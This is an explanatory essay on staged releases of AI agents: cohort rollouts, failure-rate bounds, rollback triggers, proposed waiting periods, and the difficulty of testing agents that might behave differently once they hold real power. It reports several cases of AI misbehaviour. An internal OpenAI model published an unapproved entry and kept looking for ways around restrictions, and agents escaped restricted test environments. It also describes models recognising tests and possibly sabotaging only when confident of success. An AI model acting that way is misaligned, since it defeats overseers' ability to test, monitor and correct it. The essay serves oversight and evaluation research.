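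Searching for traces of a system's earlier output works only if something recognisable remains. OpenAI could count the records that used PowerCool because the contestants credited the entry. If they had rewritten the method and left out the credit, a search for the model's own words would have found nothing.

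## Running a limited release to gather what tests cannot

Random refusals and searches for a system's own traces work only once the system is in real use. A developer that wants the results before most of its customers depend on the system has to release it to a few of them first. Software companies already do this. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), for example, describes sending 1–5% of traffic to each new version of a support agent while engineers watch the error rate, customers' ratings and how often the agent passes a conversation to a person.

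A limited release like this will quickly show if a new version is broken. To find out what happens in month three, the developer has to keep the same customers on it for three months and release it to everyone else later.

### Keeping the first group ahead

Suppose the company that makes the wholesaler's purchasing agent plans to sell it to 10,000 wholesalers. It starts with 300 and makes the rest wait 60 days. If none of the 300 has a serious failure in that time, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on each wholesaler's chance of a serious failure by day 60.

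The other wholesalers start on day 60, so the first 300 agents reach any given age two months before the newer ones do. On day 100, for example, the first 300 are 100 days old and the newer agents are 40 days old.

This works only while the first group keeps running and someone keeps watching it. If the company closes the trial on day 60 and stops reading the records, then on day 121 the other customers will reach an age that nobody has observed. The company would also lose its lead if it wiped the first group's memory files during an update, because part of the accumulated state would start over.

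A 1% limit could still mean 97 failures among the remaining 9,700 wholesalers in the first 60 days. The company can lower the limit by adding a second group of 3,000 before it releases the agent to everyone. The table shows the highest chance of failure consistent with having seen no failures at each point.

| Day | Age of first 300 | Age of next 3,000 | Age of the other 6,700 | Highest chance of failure |
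|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 days | Just starting | Waiting | 1% by age 60 |
| 120 | 120 days | 60 days | Just starting | 0.1% by age 60, 1% by age 120 |
| 180 | 180 days | 120 days | 60 days | 0.1% by age 120, 1% by age 180 |

With the second group, the last 6,700 wholesalers could expect at most about six failures in their first 60 days, but they would have to wait another two months to start.

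The lead also has to be long enough for the company to notice and respond to a problem. Suppose agents begin to overpay at day 45, the overpayments show up only in monthly accounts, and the company then needs ten days to find the cause and change the agent. The fix could arrive 40 days after the overpayments began. With a lead of two weeks, the newer customers would have been overpaying for 26 days by then, while with a lead of 60 days, none of them would have started.

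### Decisions to make in advance

Volunteers would probably be the wholesalers most enthusiastic about AI, so the company would do better to pick its first customers at random from everyone who has ordered the agent and offer them a discount for going first.

The 300 wholesalers shouldn't all start on the same day. If prices rise for all of them in the eighth week, the cause could be suppliers learning the agent's habits or something that happened in the market that week. If the company instead starts 100 wholesalers on each of three dates three weeks apart, a problem that appears in the eighth week of each intake probably comes from how long the agent has been running, while one that appears in all three intakes on the same date probably comes from outside the deployment. The last intake still has to start 60 days before the wider release.

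Each week after a deployment starts, the company could record how far prices exceed the market, how large suppliers' second offers are, how long employees take to approve an order, and how many planted fake orders they catch. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a checklist for organisations, recommends keeping complete logs of an agent's actions for at least as long as the rollout lasts, indexed by task, date and outcome. The company would also need to index them by the age of each deployment.

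If 90 of the 300 customers stop using the agent before day 60, the clean record covers only 210, and the limit rises from 1% to 1.4%. The 1.4% limit assumes they left for reasons unrelated to the agent's failures. If some of them quit because the agent was losing them money, the company should count them as failures.

Before anyone relies on the new version, the company can cheaply run it in a *shadow deployment*, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version but controls nothing. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes this method for AI systems that control robots. It would show how the new purchasing agent responds to real quotes, but not how suppliers respond to the new agent, because they would still be dealing with the old one.

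Once the new version is in control, the same framework allows four responses to what the monitors find: continue, restrict the system, pass the decision to a person, or go back to the old version. The company should decide in advance which finding leads to which response, for example:

| What happens in the first group | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent sends an order above its limit without approval | Stop all 300 agents that day |
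| Prices rise more than 3% above the market at the same age in two intakes | Postpone the wider release and look for the cause |
| Employees catch fewer than half of the fake orders | Keep the agent running, but have a second person check large orders |
| An agent starts using its tools in an unusual way | Have a person approve every order until someone can explain it |

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists similar triggers for returning to an old version, including alerts about leaked data and abnormal tool use. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that a first release should have limits on users, tools, time and budget, and that a named person should have the authority to stop it. Lonkar's framework is a proposal tested only in a statistical simulation, but these rules are sensible. When a launch date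 is close, a rule written beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad sign, such as the expert testers' unease about the flattering GPT-4o.

Rules with numerical thresholds can also trigger by accident. If the company checks prices every week for eight weeks, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 34%, assuming the checks are independent. Limiting each check to a 0.6% chance keeps the total below 5%, but the company will then notice small real changes later. Statisticians have developed more efficient methods for repeated checks, and Lonkar lists some of them.

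Lonkar is also concerned about slow decline over several releases. Suppose the company accepts a new version if its prices are at most 2% worse than the previous version's. After five releases, prices could be about 10% worse than at the start, even though every version passed. To prevent this, the company should also compare each version with one fixed older version.

Returning to the old version restores the software but, as Lonkar notes, can't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world. The wholesaler would still have to honour its contracts, and its suppliers would still remember that it accepts second offers. To have something to return to, the wholesaler may also need to keep an older model available and retain an employee who can still buy by hand.

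### The failures that OpenAI's tests had missed

OpenAI followed several of these steps with the internal model that published the unapproved contest entry. It designed the model to work by itself for very long periods and allowed limited, monitored use inside the company. Several kinds of failure then appeared that its existing tests had missed. When earlier models hit a restriction, they usually gave up and returned to the user, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. In some cases, each step looked acceptable, and the problem was visible only in the whole sequence.

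OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the model to remember them better. A new monitoring system reads each session as a whole, and can pause it and alert the user. OpenAI checked these changes by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

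Real use was valuable because it showed OpenAI what to look for, and OpenAI could then write tests for these failures. The failures seem to have depended mostly on long runs with many steps, which testers can stage, rather than on months passing. One of the two that OpenAI describes in detail happened while its own staff were running a benchmark, so a longer staged test might have found it without a release.

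The results after the pause are encouraging but limited. The replay tested the safeguards on the incidents that had inspired them, so it couldn't show how well they would catch a new kind of failure. OpenAI's account also doesn't give the number of users or sessions, so readers can't use the rule of three to estimate how high the failure rate could still be after several clean weeks. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that OpenAI stopped training in September after its agents again got out of a restricted test environment. This happened in training, not in the limited release, but it suggests that fixing the known gaps may leave others open.

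The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that testing before release can't anticipate every way a system might fail. It notes that some error-prone models scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, which it takes as a sign that some harms appear only in real use. OpenAI's case supports the weaker claim that some harms appear *first* in real use.

### Proposals for how long to wait

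In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a compulsory wait for the most capable new models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. During the wait, the developer could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop the technology safely, but he opposes stopping altogether, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

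The wait is meant to keep AI from building better AI faster than people can follow. Amodei compares it to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. Unlike a trial before release, the wait restricts one use of the model and doesn't require the developer to watch a first group of customers. The developer could still do so, since Amodei would leave other uses open during the wait.

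Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models as an experiment. Its staff can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait, according to Parekh's blog post *AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days reflects pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

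Critics of the plan think that even the longer wait is too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates come from a single forecasting model and are very uncertain, as Lifland acknowledges. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was already unimpressed by Amodei's earlier call to slow down and thinks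 14 days is hopelessly inadequate.

Waiting 60 days instead of 14 gives much stronger evidence about slow failures. Suppose a developer runs 300 deployments during the wait and none of them fail. If the hazard grows in proportion to age, 300 clean 14-day runs are consistent with a failure chance of up to 34% by day 90. With 60-day runs, the limit is about 2%.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that several recent US state laws require companies to publish their safety practices, and argues that such transparency is no longer enough. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's proposed federal law would make developers publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Regular reports suit slow changes fairly well, because each can describe how deployments have aged since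 the last. But reports alone don't delay wider release until a first group has used the system for some time.

Deadlines can also leave too little time for long tests. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposed US framework under which a government body would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. The evaluators could not block a release, and if they didn't finish by a deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute's main worry is that the evaluators would have too few staff. More staff wouldn't help them catch a failure that takes 90 days to develop if the deadline came sooner.

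### What a clean trial leaves open

Competition also makes it hard to give the first group a long head start. According to Parekh, Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI updated GPT-4o about once every 73 days. If it had kept a first group 60 days ahead each time, everyone else would have received each version about 13 days before its replacement was ready. A company in that position will probably shorten the trial, or skip it for updates that look minor, as the flattering GPT-4o update might have looked.

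One compromise is to run the full trial on only every third or fourth version and shorter checks on the others. Since employees keep their habits when the model changes, the company can keep following the same customers through several updates. It would learn less about any one model but more about how months of use affect the people around it.

Wider use can also produce conditions that the first group never faced. A supplier might have one customer among the first 300 wholesalers and 60 among the full 10,000. If each customer sends one request a week, the supplier sees about nine of the agent's bids during the 60-day trial and about nine a day after the full release. If it can tell that the same agent writes them all, it will learn the agent's habits far sooner than any supplier in the trial did. The company can test for this by choosing some of its first customers from one region, so that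 local suppliers receive the agent's bids as often as they would after the full release, though those suppliers may not be typical of suppliers elsewhere.

People may also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Employees who know that the company records their approval times may keep reading orders before approving them for as long as the trial lasts. The company could check for this by measuring a random sample of later customers in the same way, although those customers would also have to know about the measurement.

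Some agents may keep learning after release, for example by adjusting the model itself to each customer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical system that learns to please its users and gradually refuses fewer harmful requests, until an earlier test of its refusals is no longer accurate. Results from the first group in a limited release would go out of date in the same way, and two agents that had been running for the same length of time might have learned quite different things.

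The first group also bears the risk of the problems the trial is meant to find. The 300 wholesalers can accept that risk in exchange for a discount, but their suppliers have not agreed to it, and neither have the employees whose jobs could suffer if the agent loses money. A company can reduce the harm by limiting what the agent may spend, paying for losses, and choosing customers who could survive a bad month.

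A limited release finds failures by letting them happen. That is acceptable when an agent overpays for paper cups, but not when the failure must never happen even once, such as an agent shutting down a hospital's computers. Even if 300 hospitals ran the agent for 60 days without trouble, the chance of a shutdown at each hospital over that period could still be as high as 1%. The simplest safeguard is to remove the agent's ability to do the damage. That works for a purchasing agent, which doesn't need access to the company's savings, but not for an agent that maintains a hospital's network, which has to be able to change it.

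### Safe tests and dangerous deployments

Developers would like to know from tests alone how an agent will behave once it has real power. *The safe-to-dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, by Charlie Griffin and colleagues, describes a basic obstacle to this for agents that might hide bad intentions. A test must limit the harm the agent can do, but a useful deployment has to give it some power to affect the world, and so to do harm. A capable agent could look for this difference and misbehave only where it can do damage.

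More realistic tests still differ from deployment. Suppose the testers of the hospital agent build a copy of the network with invented patients and staff. Shutting down the copy hurts nobody, however detailed it is, and the testers have to keep it that way. They could label one copy "test" and another "deployment" and see whether the agent treats them differently, but both are tests. An agent that recognises this would behave well in both and could still cause harm in a real hospital.

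The agent also needs only to recognise a few real situations with certainty and act in those, even if it is generally poor at telling tests from real use.

A limited release avoids part of this problem because the agent's actions have real effects. But if the first version may spend only €500 at a time, an agent with bad aims has reason to wait until it can spend €50,000. The same shift happens again each time a developer gives an agent more power.

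Tests are not always safe. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) points out that AI systems can harm outside organisations during a test, partly because testers sometimes deliberately relax safeguards to see what the system would do without them. The runs in which AISI's agents went outside their limits are an example. Such harm makes tests more dangerous than their designers intend, but it is a poor way to make them realistic, because nobody would choose to run a test that harms strangers.

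### How far researchers can get around the problem

Some researchers think tests can improve a great deal before the shift becomes the main obstacle. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) accepts that a perfectly realistic test with no precautions could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. But it argues that researchers could make current tests much more realistic without making them much more dangerous, for instance by giving agents goals unlikely to lead to serious harm, or by putting them in settings where harm is difficult to cause.

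Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of work helps. After it rewrote the scenarios in Petri, its automated testing tool, to make them more plausible, ten models showed less awareness that they were being tested. The measure relied on transcripts, so it could miss a model that noticed the test but gave no sign of it.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, is less optimistic. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, he describes a short training run in which a model became more aware of being tested, even though researchers had removed every example where it showed such awareness. Hobbhahn expects the same to happen at any company that trains models by rewarding them for completing tasks. Testers would then have to keep improving their scenarios just to prevent models from recognising them more often.

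In *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift*, Griffin and colleagues suggest using trusted people in a model's place to find out how well it could tell a test from deployment. Because these people can safely have real power, a group of them would work in an environment with real internet access and real computers, as a deployed agent would, and also in a version of the planned test. If skilled people with AI help can't tell the two apart, a model of about the same ability probably can't either.

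Models are better than people at picking up subtle cues in text, so the researchers would also train the model to sort the testers' transcripts into tests and real use. This is safe because the model only labels transcripts and takes no actions. But labeling doesn't capture everything a model could do on its own, since a model that picked up a cue might use it to decide where to look next. People also notice that simulated users reply too quickly, and a model may not. That would make the test look easier to spot than it is for a model, which is an error on the cautious side.

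The plan is expensive and covers only models up to about the level of a human expert. The researchers expect models far beyond that level to recognise tests. Amodei writes that AI is already surpassing people in one field after another, so the method may not stay useful for long.

A reader commenting on the proposal raised a harder problem. An agent that needs to act only once can wait for the most obviously real situation it meets. The human testers would probably never see that situation, just as they would probably never see a dangerous aim that arises once in a million tasks. They might do no better than chance at telling real situations from tests in everything they saw, and still badly underestimate the risk.

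Another reply is that a model with bad aims is unlikely to hide them perfectly. Before any serious failure, there should be lesser ones, such as a clumsy attempt at sabotage in a situation the model wrongly took to be real. OpenAI's pause shows how useful such failures can be, since a developer can study them, write tests for them and hold the model back. But UK AISI warns that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its own methods might miss this. Griffin and colleagues also consider the possibility that a language model has no steady aims to reveal. If it is more like an actor who can play different characters, it might first play a harmful one in real use, without any warning in training.

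Lesser failures are therefore good evidence when they appear. Their absence means much less, especially for models that are good at planning.

Researchers can also look inside the model. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes training 480 *probes*, simple formulas that read a model's internal activity, one for each combination of six sets of examples and the model's 80 layers. One kind of probe compares the activity associated with the words "testing" and "deployment". If a probe works, testers can see whether a model treats a situation as a test even when it writes nothing about it. Testers can also change the internal activity to make the model less aware of the test and see whether it behaves worse.

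Suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested has its own difficulties. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found two kinds of awareness in the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Sometimes the model reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. A researcher who treats the two kinds as one may therefore make the model more or less compliant, depending on which kind the method mostly removes.

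Researchers also need to check probes against cases where they know the right answer. Griffin and colleagues point out that, for real deployments of a new model, those cases don't exist until the developer releases it. Researchers can check a probe on an older model already in use, but they then have to assume that the probe works the same way on a more capable successor. A limited release would supply some of the missing cases, but only for the amount of power the developer is willing to give the model at that stage.
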